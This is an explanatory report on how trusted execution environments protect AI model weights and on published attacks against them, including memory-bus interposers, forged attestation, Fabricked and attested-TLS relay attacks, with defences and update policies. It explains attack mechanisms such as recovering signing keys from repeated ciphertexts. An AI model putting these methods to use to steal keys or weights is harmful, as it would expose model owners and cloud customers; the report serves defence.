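Methods for computing on encrypted weights are far too slow for a large model, so a server has to decrypt the weights to use them. If the machine is rented, its owner's administrators could normally copy the decrypted weights.

A TEE is meant to prevent this. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes it as separating three roles: a cloud company runs the chip, the chip's maker secures it, and the customer controls the data. Intel's SGX protects a single program, called an enclave, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP each protect a whole virtual machine.

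Large models do most of their calculations on graphics processors (GPUs), not on the server's main processor (CPU). NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs have a confidential mode that encrypts data sent to and from the GPU, and they can sign their own attestation reports. But a program on the CPU must still request the data key, decrypt the weights and send them to the GPU. That program must run in a protected virtual machine, or the server's operator could read the weights before they reach the GPU.

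The customer therefore relies on two reports, one from the CPU and one from the GPU. The GPU's report shows that a genuine NVIDIA GPU is in confidential mode, but not which computer it is connected to. The software in the protected virtual machine has to check the connection. An attacker who can forge the CPU's report can run software that skips this check and present a genuine report from a GPU in another building.

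The CPU is also physically easier to attack, because its memory usually comes in separate modules that a technician can unplug, while the GPU's memory sits inside the same package as its processor.

### The same value gives the same ciphertext

Data travels between the CPU and its memory modules along exposed electrical connections. A TEE encrypts the data before it leaves the processor, so someone who taps the connections sees only ciphertext. On current Intel and AMD servers, this encryption is deterministic, meaning the ciphertext depends only on the key, the memory address and the value. The table shows this with made-up ciphertexts.

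| Write | Address | Value | Deterministic ciphertext | Ciphertext if a changing number were mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 5 | 7C | 7C |
| Second | 100 | 8 | E1 | 49 |
| Third | 100 | 5 | 7C | B3 |
| Fourth | 200 | 5 | 2F | D0 |

An observer without the key can't tell that 7C means 5, but can see that the first and third values are the same. If the observer later learns that the first value was 5, every 7C at address 100 reveals another 5. The observer learns nothing about the fourth value because it was written to a different address.

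This works best on data with few possible values. The encryption handles 16 bytes at a time, enough for eight 16-bit weights, which can take 2^128 combinations of values. Useful repeats should therefore be rare among weights. The weights may not be completely safe, since Unmitigated Risk lists a 2024 attack called HyperTheft that extracted model weights by observing ciphertext. But cryptographic keys are easier targets, because programs often process them in small pieces.

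Chip makers had already tried to hide the ciphertext from software. As Wilke explains in a doctoral thesis, SGX and TDX prevent the host's software from reading or writing it, while SEV-SNP originally prevented only writing. AMD's Zen 5 server processors added a feature called Ciphertext Hiding, which also prevents reading. An interposer bypasses these restrictions because it reads the electrical signals directly.

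### How repeats expose a signing key

Common elliptic-curve signatures use a new secret number for each signature. To calculate with this number, a program often splits it into short pieces and uses each piece to pick one of a few precomputed values. An observer who knows which ciphertext belongs to which precomputed value can work out the pieces.

Suppose the secret number has eight bits and the program handles two at a time. There are four prepared values, with these ciphertexts:

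| Piece of the secret number | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ciphertext of the prepared value | 4D | B2 | 7C | E9 |

If the observer sees 7C, B2, 7C and E9 during signing, the secret number is 10011011 in binary, or 155.

Programmers often make signing code constant-time, so that it takes equally long whatever the secret is. This protects against an attacker who measures how long signing takes, but the prepared values still differ, and so do their ciphertexts.

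An attacker who learns the secret number can then calculate the permanent signing key, as with a predictable generator like Dual EC. A signature contains two public numbers, r and s. The signer calculates s = (h + r × d) / k, where h is the document's hash, d is the signing key and k is the secret number, keeping only remainders after division by a fixed number. For example, if the fixed number is 11 and h = 4, r = 5, d = 7 and k = 3, then h + r × d is 39, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 11. Dividing 6 by 3 gives s = 2.

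Someone who has learned that k is 3 can reverse the calculation. Multiplying s by k gives 6, and subtracting h leaves 2. The signing key must be the number that leaves a remainder of 2 when multiplied by 5 and divided by 11. That number is 7, because 7 × 5 is 35, which is 3 × 11 + 2. Real signatures use numbers of about 256 bits, but a computer can still do this step almost instantly.

### WireTap and Battering RAM

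In 2020, Lee, Jung and colleagues had already shown, in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, that an attacker who taps a server's memory can learn what a program is doing from the addresses it uses, even if the data is encrypted. They put the cost of the equipment at about $170,000, which later work showed to be far too high.

In September 2025 two teams did it for much less money on DDR4, an older generation of server memory. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University built WireTap, which only reads the memory traffic. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, they spent under $1,000 on hardware and took less than 45 minutes to get a key that could sign false SGX reports. They used a forged report to join the test version of Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its data confidential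 inside SGX, and received the secret its members share.

Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, alters the traffic with a board that costs about $50. It makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory, so an attacker can use one to reach data that the processor protects at the other. Intel and AMD check for such duplicates when a server starts, but the researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that their board can create them afterwards.

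Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, describes how the Battering RAM team used this access. On Intel machines, they copied ciphertext from a victim's enclave into an enclave of their own, where the processor decrypted it. On AMD machines, they recorded the encrypted hash of a legitimate virtual machine and put it back while a malicious virtual machine was starting. AMD's security processor then attested the malicious machine as genuine.

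Keysight noted on 22 October that these weaknesses did not directly apply to DDR5, the memory in newer servers, or to TDX. Six days later, the WireTap researchers and their colleagues published an attack on both.

### TEE.fail: stealing Intel's proof

The Hacker News (2025) credits TEE.fail to researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and a company called Synkhronix. In *TEE.fail* (2026), Chuang, Seto and colleagues built a DDR5 interposer from second-hand parts for under $1,000 and tested fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 processors. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also lists fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors.

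The interposer could monitor only one of the server's memory channels. But the attacker in this scenario controls the operating system, as a dishonest cloud company would, and could place the important data in memory on that channel.

The researchers' main target was a small Intel-supplied program that both SGX and TDX depend on for attestation. It holds the machine's certification key, a key Intel has vouched for, and uses it to approve the attestation key that signs reports. The researchers recovered the certification key by matching ciphertexts during a single signing operation. They could then approve their own attestation keys and sign SGX or TDX reports for any computer.

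The machine had the status "UpToDate", Intel's rating for a system with all current security fixes, so a customer who checked the rating would have found nothing wrong. Installing updates promptly doesn't help, because the weakness is in the memory encryption itself.

The GPU demonstration used dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running programs under TDX. The researchers presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. Two applications, a code notebook and a language model chat, passed NVIDIA's attestation although they ran without any TEE protection. The forged CPU report was enough to remove the link between the GPU and the machine using it, so the researchers didn't have to break the GPU itself.

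They also attacked the full Secret Network without forging a report. Each member of the network keeps a copy of the same master key inside an enclave. The team extracted a private key from one member's enclave and used it to obtain the master key. Replacing Intel's signing program would not have prevented this, because the attack did not involve it.

On AMD, the researchers extracted signing keys from OpenSSL while it ran in a protected virtual machine with Ciphertext Hiding enabled. The result was more limited than on Intel because these keys belonged to software in the virtual machine, not to AMD's attestation system. An attacker could still steal a key that authenticates a company's server to the key management service.

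### DDRop: writes that never arrive

TEE.fail reads memory traffic but doesn't change it. Battering RAM's technique is impractical on DDR5 because this newer memory uses a different command format. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to alter what a processor reads, using an interposer that drops selected writes.

A memory module discards a command that arrives with an error and normally alerts the processor. DDRop causes such an error in a write command and suppresses the alert, so the processor continues as though the write had succeeded. The parts cost $159 per system when bought for ten systems, excluding development and assembly. Earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory down, which an observant operator might have noticed. DDRop works at full speed and takes minutes to install.

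DDRop exploits the lack of freshness, the guarantee that a processor reads the latest value written. In the table of ciphertexts above, the processor wrote 5 and then 8 to address 100. If DDRop discards the second write, the memory still contains 7C, which the processor correctly decrypts to 5. The processor cannot tell that the value should be 8. If the value recorded whether a user had permission to read a file, a revoked permission would remain in force.

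### The results on Intel and AMD

On TDX, the researchers used this method to take control of page tables, which translate a virtual machine's own addresses into locations in physical memory. Whoever controls these tables decides what memory a virtual machine can reach. TDX therefore encrypts them and lets only trusted Intel firmware change them.

When the firmware creates a new page table, it first fills the table with empty entries. DDRop discards those writes, so the processor uses data the attacker left there earlier. The attack worked every time and let a virtual machine controlled by the attacker access any physical address.

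In one demonstration, the team used this access to turn on debug mode in a victim's virtual machine. Debug mode lets the host read the machine's memory, so Intel forbids it in normal use. The team didn't have the key used to encrypt the setting, so they could only overwrite it with data that would decrypt to random bits. Each attempt had a 50 percent chance of turning debug mode on. The team then copied the victim's memory in readable form and restored the original data, leaving the victim running with no sign of interference.

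In another attack, the attacker starts a virtual machine containing a backdoor and replaces the machine's recorded hash with that of an approved one. The processor then signs a report containing the false hash, which gives the attacker a genuine signature without a leaked key.

TDX has a stricter setting, cryptographic integrity, which helps the processor detect data written with a different key. This setting would prevent the debug attack but not the forged hash, because the attacker forges the hash by changing their own virtual machine, under that machine's own key. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the researchers demonstrated direct reading of a victim's memory only under TDX's default setting.

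DDRop's reported results are weaker on AMD than on Intel. De Meulemeester and colleagues report that DDRop can interfere with SEV-SNP virtual machines, but claim forged attestation only for TDX. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* also describes the effect on SEV-SNP as more limited. This doesn't make AMD safer overall, because Battering RAM had already forged attestation on AMD's DDR4 servers.

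| Attack | Memory | Cost of equipment | Effect on traffic | Most serious results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Reads it | A key that signs SGX reports |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | About $50 | Redirects it | Access to SGX memory; false SEV-SNP attestation |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Reads it | Keys that sign SGX and TDX reports |
| DDRop | DDR5 | $159 in parts | Discards writes | Access to TDX memory; false TDX attestation |

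### Sending the data key to the wrong machine

Suppose an AI company rents Intel servers and stores its encrypted two-terabyte model at the same data centre. When a server starts, it creates a temporary pair of keys and puts the public one in its attestation report. The company's key management service checks the report, encrypts the data key with that public key and sends the encrypted key back to the server. Only the machine with the matching private key should be able to read the data key.

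An attacker can now request the data key with a false report.

| What the service checks | Report signed with a key from TEE.fail | Report from a machine with DDRop |
|---|---|---|
| Does the signature lead back to Intel? | Yes, through the stolen key | Yes, a real processor signed it |
| Is the system up to date? | Yes, if the stolen key came from such a machine | Yes, if the attacker's machine is |
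| Does the hash match the approved software? | Yes, the attacker chose the hash | Yes, the attacker replaced the hash |
| Is the report new? | Yes, the attacker can sign one at any time | Yes, the processor has just signed it |
| What receives the data key? | Any computer, even one without a TEE | A virtual machine running the attacker's software |

The service works as designed, and its log shows a normal server start. The attacker decrypts the data key and then the model. If the attacker works for the hosting company, the encrypted file is already on the company's disks, but an outsider would still need to get a copy.

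The service might also require a token from the identity service, but that helps only if the attacker can't get the token too. A newly started virtual machine often has nowhere safe to store a password, because the operator could read it from the disk, so companies may use the attestation report as the machine's login. In such a system, a false report gets the attacker past both checks.

A stolen certification key remains useful after the attacker removes the interposer, and it does not have to come from the victim's data centre. If the key management service accepts a report from any genuine Intel processor, the attacker can buy a server, extract its key in a private laboratory and use it against a company on another continent. The same is true of a DDRop machine if the attacker can reach the key management service over the network.

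An attacker with access to the company's own server may not need a false report. They could use the debug attack to copy the data key from the protected virtual machine, along with any weights in the CPU's memory on their way to the GPU. TEE.fail might reveal the temporary private key that protects the data key in transit.

### The dispute over physical access

Intel, AMD and NVIDIA all exclude physical attacks from the threats their TEEs are meant to withstand, according to Wombatech (2025). Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by pointing to a 2021 paper in which it had said that this type of memory encryption gives limited protection against someone with access to the hardware. It declined to list the attacks as vulnerabilities and kept that position after TEE.fail. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company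 plans no mitigations. Intel and AMD gave the same answer to DDRop, according to SC Media.

De Meulemeester and colleagues reply that customers use confidential computing to protect data even from the cloud company, which has physical access to every server it owns. They say a technician or contractor could install a board, someone could tamper with a memory module before delivery, or a government could compel the operator to give it access. The attacker needs only one short visit and can do the rest through software.

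The vendors' position is reasonable when the operator is trustworthy. A large cloud company has guards, cameras and records of who enters each room. A TEE still offers some protection against an intruder who breaks into the company's network from abroad, because that person can't plug in a board. Chuang and colleagues accept that the manufacturers designed server TEEs for data centres with physical security. Much of their criticism concerns blockchain networks that let anyone join with a server at home.

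But the vendors' position is harder to reconcile with their marketing. In its annual platform security report, Intel (2026) promises "end-to-end protection" for sensitive AI workloads. An AI company could easily take that to include protection from data centre staff, especially since companies usually use a TEE so that they don't have to trust those staff.

Excluding physical attacks also makes little sense when an attacker can make false reports using their own server, because the victim's guards and cameras are then irrelevant. Intel responds that customers should find out who controls the machines they trust. This is sound advice, but it shifts an important part of the work to customers.

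The equipment is cheap enough for even the least capable attackers on RAND's scale, who have up to $1,000. Skill and access are larger obstacles, though skill may matter less now that the DDRop team has published its designs. Even if vendors excluded physical attacks, they would still have to answer for others. The Fabricked attack on AMD, described in Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, needs no physical access.

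### Remedies and their costs

The cheapest useful measure is to accept attestation reports only from approved processors. An AI company knows which servers it owns or rents, so its key management service can keep a list of their processors and reject reports from all others. An attacker could then no longer get past the check with a key from a server they bought. Intel says that operators can identify their machines during attestation by the certificates they hold. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects have begun to check the location or identity of processors.

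The company has to update the list whenever it replaces a server, and it has to approve spare machines elsewhere before moving the model to them. A large AI company can probably manage that. But the list doesn't protect against someone who installs an interposer in an approved server, because the certificate identifies the processor, not the hardware attached to it. The company therefore has to trust the operator again, at least with the hardware.

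Cryptographic integrity can reduce the damage from such an insider. Intel recommends it against attacks like Battering RAM, and it is available on fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors. It would also prevent DDRop's debug attack, so a company with suitable servers has good reason to turn it on. But it doesn't stop an interposer that only reads memory, and DDRop can still forge the hash of the attacker's own virtual machine.

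Operators could guard against the boards by sealing servers, inspecting memory modules on delivery and sending two people whenever someone opens a machine. Memory modules fail fairly often in a large data centre, so these rules would delay many ordinary repairs. Software checks are a poor substitute. They might have detected the equipment used for TEE.fail because it made memory unusually slow, but DDRop runs at normal speed.

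A complete fix needs new hardware. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors through a microcode update, and the Battering RAM team thinks the design needs a fundamental change. Older SGX processors for personal computers protected against replayed data, but they supported only 512 megabytes of encrypted memory. Intel dropped that protection from the server versions so they could support about a terabyte.

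To ensure freshness, the processor could keep a counter for every 64 bytes of memory, increase it at each write and include it in the encryption. Old data would then fail the check, and repeated values would produce different ciphertexts, which would also defeat TEE.fail's method. But with eight bytes per counter, a terabyte of memory needs 125 gigabytes of counters, far more than can fit inside the processor.

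The counters therefore have to go into ordinary memory, where an attacker could replace them with old ones. A second layer of counters can protect the first, a third the second, and so on until the last is small enough to keep on the chip. If each 64-byte block holds eight counters, 512 megabytes of memory needs eight layers to get down to a single block, and a terabyte needs 12. One read could require several more to check the layers above it. Processors can save time by keeping recently used counters on the chip, but models are so large that this may not save much.

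*SecDDR* (2022) proposes a lower-overhead approach that protects the connection between the processor and the memory chips. It is designed to withstand attackers who can read or alter traffic anywhere on that connection, including on the memory module. It doesn't cover attacks inside the chips' packages, which require much more delicate work. Memory manufacturers would have to adopt it along with the processor makers, so it can't protect servers already in use. Neither approach hides the addresses that a program uses, which Lee and colleagues exploited in 2020.

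Companies will probably use today's servers for several more years. In the meantime, a key management service can require more than a valid attestation report. It could release a data key automatically only to an approved processor that the company's own scheduling system has just restarted, and send any other request to a person for approval. An extra request from a forged machine would then stand out even if its attestation report were perfect. An insider who waits for a genuine restart could still get the key, so the company would also need to control who can open the server.

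## False proof of a trusted machine: Fabricked and diverted attestation

TEE.fail and DDRop let an attacker produce false attestation reports, but only after someone attaches a board to the server. In 2026 researchers disclosed flaws that let an attacker defeat attestation with software alone. They affect AMD processors, Intel processors, and the protocols that deliver attestation reports over a network.

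### What an attestation report leaves out

An attestation report contains a hash of the virtual machine's software, version numbers for the processor's firmware, and settings such as whether debug mode is on. It also has a free field that the software in the virtual machine fills in.

The processor's signature doesn't show who owns the machine or where it is. It also doesn't show that the machine in the report is the one at the other end of the connection, because anyone can forward a report. The processor records the hash at startup, so the report can't show what happens to the virtual machine afterwards.

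### Fabricked: writes that go nowhere

An AMD server processor consists of several small chips joined by an internal network called Infinity Fabric. When part of the processor reads or writes an address, the network routes the request to memory or to a device such as a network card. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde of ETH Zurich showed in *FABRICKED* that a malicious host can change these routes and so disable SEV-SNP.

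AMD's Secure Processor sets the routing rules for memory when the server starts. The motherboard's firmware sets the rules for devices, then sends the Secure Processor a request to lock them. The cloud company controls this firmware, so AMD designed SEV-SNP to be safe even if the firmware is malicious. But the Secure Processor never checked that the rules were locked, so modified firmware could leave them unlocked by not sending the request.

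The researchers found that open device rules were harmful because the network also applied them to the Secure Processor's requests, even those meant for memory. For example, if memory occupies addresses 0 to 9,999 and an attacker adds a rule that sends addresses 5,000 to 5,999 to a device that doesn't exist, the Secure Processor's requests to those addresses won't reach memory.

| What writes to address 5,500 | Rule the network applies | Result |
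|---|---|---|
| An ordinary processor core | Memory rule | Memory stores the value |
| The Secure Processor | Device rule | The value disappears without an error |

SEV-SNP uses a permission table in memory to control access to each 4-kilobyte page. The host can write to the table until SEV-SNP starts, when the Secure Processor fills it with safe entries. In the attack, the host writes its own entries first and reroutes the table's addresses, so the safe entries never reach it. The Secure Processor still reports success. Some entries protect the table itself, and an attacker who leaves those open can change any other entry later.

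The researchers used this for two attacks. In one, they waited until a virtual machine had passed attestation, then turned on debug mode to expose its memory. As with DDRop, each attempt had a 50 percent chance of success. Over 1,006 runs, the attack took an average of 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds. The victim could not detect the failed attempts.

In the other attack, Fabricked started an approved virtual machine and copied its encrypted hash. It then started a different virtual machine and replaced that machine's hash with the copy just before the machine requested an attestation report. This worked every time. Battering RAM needed a circuit board to do this, but Fabricked needs only control of the host's software and the motherboard's firmware.

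A dishonest cloud company could get that control more easily than an outside intruder could. Many motherboards accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, which may stop an intruder who has administrator rights. But cloud companies often use their own custom boards, and SEV-SNP doesn't check the firmware's signature.

### AMD's repair

Schlüter and colleagues tested only one processor, an EPYC 9135 from the Zen 5 generation, because they had no suitable motherboard for older ones. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), published on 14 April, describes the flaw (CVE-2025-54510) as affecting "some Zen 5-based products". But it also lists fixes for Zen 3 and Zen 4 servers, so their owners have good reason to update too. The researchers reported the flaw in August 2025, and AMD released the fixes for its main server processors between 26 November and 15 December.

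AMD attributes the flaw to the missing check on the lock. It doesn't mention in its notice the order in which the network applies its rules. That order may be built into the hardware. According to Schlüter and colleagues, the attack becomes infeasible if the Secure Processor makes sure the rules are locked and then recalculates which addresses belong to memory.

Other attacks use the same network. In *BREAKFAST*, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde changed the addresses of devices inside the processor and made the Secure Processor write values of the attacker's choice. So even if one set of rules is locked, the host may still be able to misdirect the Secure Processor in another way.

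### A genuine report from the wrong machine

Even if every processor is repaired, a key management service can still send a data key to the wrong computer. The service usually connects to servers over TLS, and attested TLS protocols add an attestation report to the connection. Muhammad Usama Sardar, a researcher at TU Dresden, and his colleagues found two kinds of attack on these protocols.

*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) examines two designs, one from Intel and one proposed to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Both replace the server's usual certificate, which ties the server to a name, with an attestation report. The client can then verify that the machine it has reached is running approved software, but not whose machine it is.

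In a diversion attack, an attacker redirects a client's connection to another machine that runs the same software. That machine's attestation report is genuine, so every check passes. If the attacker has already broken the machine's protection, for instance with an interposer, they can read whatever the client sends.

In a relay attack, the attacker answers the client's connection, gets a report from an honest machine and forwards it. The client checks that report but sends its data to the attacker. Designers try to prevent this by putting a value in the report's free field that ties the report to one connection.

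Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, tested seven such values with ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. Four were single items: the random number that a client sends in any TLS connection, a random number chosen for attestation, a value calculated from the client's opening message, and the server's temporary public key. The other three combined these items. None of the seven prevented relay attacks under the researchers' assumptions, which allowed for a leaked private key.

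Some of the values offer partial protection. A new random number for each attestation stops an attacker from reusing an old report, but the attacker can pass the number to an honest machine and get a new report. The server's public key protects better, because an attacker who only forwards the report can't use the connection without the matching private key. But if that key leaks, the attacker can pose as the server.

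The private key can leak even if the attacker can't read an honest machine's memory. This matters because an attacker who could read that memory could wait for the data key to arrive there, without needing a leaked private key. An outside system may have supplied the private key, or a faulty random number generator may have made it predictable. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, cite a flaw in some Zen 5 processors that could return poor random numbers while signalling success. They don't claim that it exposed any particular product. An attestation report wouldn't reveal either kind of leak, because the processor signs the public key without checking how the software made it or who else has the private key.

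### Why the report comes too early

In all seven tests, the server sent its report during the handshake, the opening exchange in which two computers agree on keys. The key that later encrypts the client's data depends on almost the whole handshake, including messages the server sends after the report, so the report can't contain a value derived from that key.

A report sent after the handshake can. Suppose the computers use Diffie-Hellman with the public number 5 and keep only remainders after division by 23. The client's secret is 6, the attacker's is 3 and the honest server's is 4.

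| Connection | Values the two sides send | Shared key |
|---|---|---|
| Client and attacker | 5^6, leaving 8, and 5^3, leaving 10 | 10^6, leaving 6 |
| Attacker and honest server | 5^3, leaving 10, and 5^4, leaving 4 | 10^4, leaving 18 |

The honest server's key is 18 and the client's is 6. If the server puts a value derived from its key in the report, the client sees that the value doesn't match its own key and rejects the report. The attacker could instead pass along the client's 8 and the server's 4 unchanged, but the two would then share a key the attacker doesn't know, so the attacker couldn't read the data.

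### The affected products and the IETF

The official entry for CVE-2026-33697 covers versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 of Cocos AI, a confidential computing system, on AMD and Intel processors. According to CVEFeed's *CoCoS attested TLS is vulnerable to relay attacks*, an attacker must first extract the temporary private key. There was no complete workaround, but OpenCVE's copy of the entry (2026) suggests updating firmware, checking every field in the attestation report and, where possible, having both sides attest and present certificates from a certificate authority.

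The researchers found the same weakness in Edgeless Systems' Contrast, a prototype from the Confidential Computing Consortium (an industry group), and Meta's Private Processing, which SC Media describes as a system for WhatsApp. Sardar (2026) notes in *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS* that the security company Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's system extensively, but without the mathematical methods his team used.

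Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs* discusses the findings, and Edgeless published a security notice in July 2026. The consortium archived its prototype that month. In September, another company, Privasys, moved two of its software libraries to attestation after the handshake. Sardar and colleagues still considered both Contrast and Meta's system vulnerable at that point.

Their IETF draft compares CVE-2026-33697's severity score of 7.5 with Fabricked's 5.9, and concludes that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The scores are poor evidence for this, because they come from different organisations and use different versions of the CVSS scale. TEE.fail has no score because it is a physical attack. The draft also counts 14 published entries, but three of them describe the same Cocos AI flaw.

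Some other entries describe serious errors that would be easier to exploit. For example, Cocos AI could accept an AMD report whose free field was empty, so nothing tied the report to the connection. This is the same kind of mistake as the missing tenant check in Azure AD Graph.

Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* argues that the researchers broke one way of building the protocol, not the hardware or attestation itself. Anjuna has an interest in the answer because it sells confidential computing software, but the distinction is sound. The same processor can also produce a report that the server sends after the handshake.

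The IETF has set up a working group called SEAT to standardise attested TLS. Sardar, who campaigned for the group, says it is the first in the IETF's history whose charter includes formal analysis, the kind of mathematical checking his team did. One vulnerable proposal was withdrawn by its authors on 23 July 2026. A successor still sends a report during the handshake but adds another afterwards. Sardar and colleagues argue that the early report then adds complexity for no benefit.

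They prefer a proposal that sends the report only after the handshake. In April, Sardar listed no known attacks on it, but he wrote in his talk abstract that its formal analysis was still under way. He also called it "our" proposal there, so his team has a stake in the outcome. Still, no one seems to have shown how a report sent during the handshake could match the stronger link.

### Identity as well as attestation

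A key management service must verify both what software a server runs and whose server it is. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) points out that a valid identity and a valid attestation report aren't enough if they belong to different machines. Its design ties the report to information that exists only in the current connection and checks the server's identity separately.

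*TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes proving which organisation a machine belongs to. A diversion attack would then work only if it led to another machine in the same organisation. The proposal assumes that the organisation can prevent physical attacks on its machines, so it does little for an AI company that doesn't trust its cloud provider's staff.

Encrypting the data key with a public key from the report, as in the previous section's example, gives some protection even over a relayed connection. The attacker receives the encrypted data key but can't decrypt it unless the server's private key has leaked.

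### The flaw in Intel's live migration

Cloud companies move running virtual machines between servers so they can repair or update a server without interrupting customers. Intel added this feature, called live migration, in TDX 1.5. That version added almost 35,000 lines of code to the TDX module, the trusted Intel software that protects the virtual machines.

*Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) reports on Google's review of the new code. Intel's researchers worked with Google on the review for five months in 2025, according to Intel's *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies*. The two teams found one flaw that let the host fully compromise a virtual machine and four that could leak the TDX module's confidential memory.

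Before a virtual machine migrates, a helper virtual machine on each server checks the other server's attestation against a policy, and the two helpers exchange encryption keys. The first server's TDX module encrypts the migrating machine's memory and settings. The settings control, among other things, whether the machine may migrate and whether it is in debug mode. The host transfers the encrypted data to the second server, whose TDX module decrypts it and rebuilds the machine.

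The most serious flaw, CVE-2025-30513, let the host change those settings after the module had checked them but before it used them. According to Google, quoted in SecurityWeek, a host could switch a migratable virtual machine into debug mode while the module was importing its settings. The host could then read everything in the machine, or build another machine from the decrypted contents. Because a migration can happen at any time, the customer might already have checked an accurate report and sent the data key.

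According to Intel, Microsoft's security researchers had previously worked with it for four months to review the same features, and found other problems. Google's team had the source code and a server for testing attacks, but couldn't examine the migration helper, which wasn't ready for review, or Intel's code for MCHECK, which was unavailable.

MCHECK verifies that the motherboard's firmware has set up an Intel server correctly, which is the kind of check that AMD's Secure Processor missed. Schlüter and colleagues couldn't test MCHECK either, because Intel hasn't published enough about it. The lack of a known attack like Fabricked on Intel is therefore only weak evidence that none exists.

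Intel told Google that it had fixed all five flaws, in TDX module version 1.5.24, 1.5.25 or 2.0.14 depending on the processor. Google found no evidence that anyone had used the flaws against its confidential computing customers. CRN notes that Microsoft Azure and Alibaba Cloud also use TDX, but Google's statement doesn't cover their customers.

### Which flaws an update can fix

| | Fabricked | Relay attack on attested TLS | TDX migration flaw |
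|---|---|---|---|
| What was missing | A check that the routing rules were locked | A link between the report and the key that encrypts the data | A guarantee that settings stay the same after a check |
| What is wrong with the report | Its hash can be false, or the host can turn on debug mode later | It is true of a different machine | It was true until the host changed the settings |
| Repair | New AMD firmware | A new protocol on both sides | A new TDX module |
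| How a key management service can tell | Firmware version in the report | It has to know which protocol it is using | Module version in the report |

Updating the processor can make the private key harder to steal, but it doesn't fix the protocol that the relay attack exploits. The company has to change the software at both ends and make the key management service refuse the old protocol, which an attacker could otherwise keep using.

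For the other two flaws, as for EntrySign, the service can require a minimum version. The operator's assurance that it has installed an update isn't enough, because a dishonest operator could leave some servers unrepaired or reinstall the old version. AMD gives these minimums for Fabricked:

| EPYC series | Repair released | Minimum SEV-SNP version in the report |
|---|---|---|
| 7003 | 2 December 2025 | 29, with an additional marker for the repair |
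| 8004 and 9004 | 15 December 2025 | 28 |
| 9005 | 26 November 2025 | 5 |

The numbers differ between series, so a single minimum for all AMD servers wouldn't work. A minimum of 5 would admit vulnerable servers from the older series, while a minimum of 28 could shut out repaired 9005 servers.

On AMD processors, the key that signs the attestation report depends on the firmware version and a secret in the chip, so old firmware claiming to be a newer version would fail the signature check. Fabricked, as demonstrated, changes the software's hash but not the firmware version, so the check should still reveal an unpatched server. The 7003 series is an exception because Shen and Qin extracted the chip secret.

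Intel also gives each trusted component a security version number and includes it in attestation. After a serious flaw, Intel can start a process called TCB recovery, which makes servers with older versions show a lower security status. Intel doesn't do this for every flaw, and customers decide which statuses to accept. A key management service that checks only whether Intel's signature is genuine would keep sending data keys to vulnerable servers.

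If a company raises the minimum after updating 900 of its 1,000 servers, the other 100 can't reload the model after a restart. The company should update most of its servers first, but it shouldn't wait for the last few, because an attacker needs only one outdated server that the service still accepts.

A new minimum also doesn't protect virtual machines that already hold the data key, so the company has to restart them on updated servers. Until then, it could reduce the risk from the TDX flaw by releasing data keys only to virtual machines that don't allow migration, although maintenance would then interrupt the model.

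Sometimes the fix isn't ready. The Hacker News (2026) describes two later attacks on SEV-SNP, Mior and Skyfall, which also need control of the host. AMD lists some fixes dated 12 August 2026, but it planned to give server makers the platform firmware for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December. Until a server's manufacturer releases its own update, the company can't require the fixed firmware without locking itself out, so it has to trust the server's operator or move the model to other hardware.

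## Proposed standards for protecting weights, and what they do about these attacks

A firmware update repairs one flaw in one product. An AI company can't tell which of the other products it uses will fail next, so it also needs protections that keep working after one of them has failed. Proposals from 2026 range from a list of controls that a company could introduce within a year to a new kind of hardware that would never release the weights.

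### RAND's controls for SL3

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes 262 controls to protect weights from organised cybercriminals and insiders. The controls are adapted from SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security measures, and designed for a company to introduce gradually over six to 12 months. Even over 12 months, that means about five controls a week, though a company with a competent security team will already have some of them.

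The controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. If these come from the 38 vectors that Nevo and colleagues listed in 2024, RAND has left only seven for higher levels. Backdoors are probably among the seven, because the 2024 report introduced defences against them only at SL4.

This makes sense for a backdoor like Dual EC, which required influence over a national standard. XZ Utils is a harder case, because one skilled person might have managed that attack on a small budget. A company at SL3 that worries about a similar attack would have to add its own protections, such as running its key management service on a different operating system.

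NIST's catalogue addresses weak cryptography, faulty code and stolen secrets with controls such as hardware-protected storage for keys, two-person approval for sensitive commands, security testing by a product's developer and signature checks on new software. These controls would have had mixed results in the earlier cases. Protected storage makes a signing key harder to copy, but DigiNotar's intruder got signatures from protected keys without copying them. Testing could have caught the missing tenant check in Azure AD Graph only if a tester had tried another customer's token.

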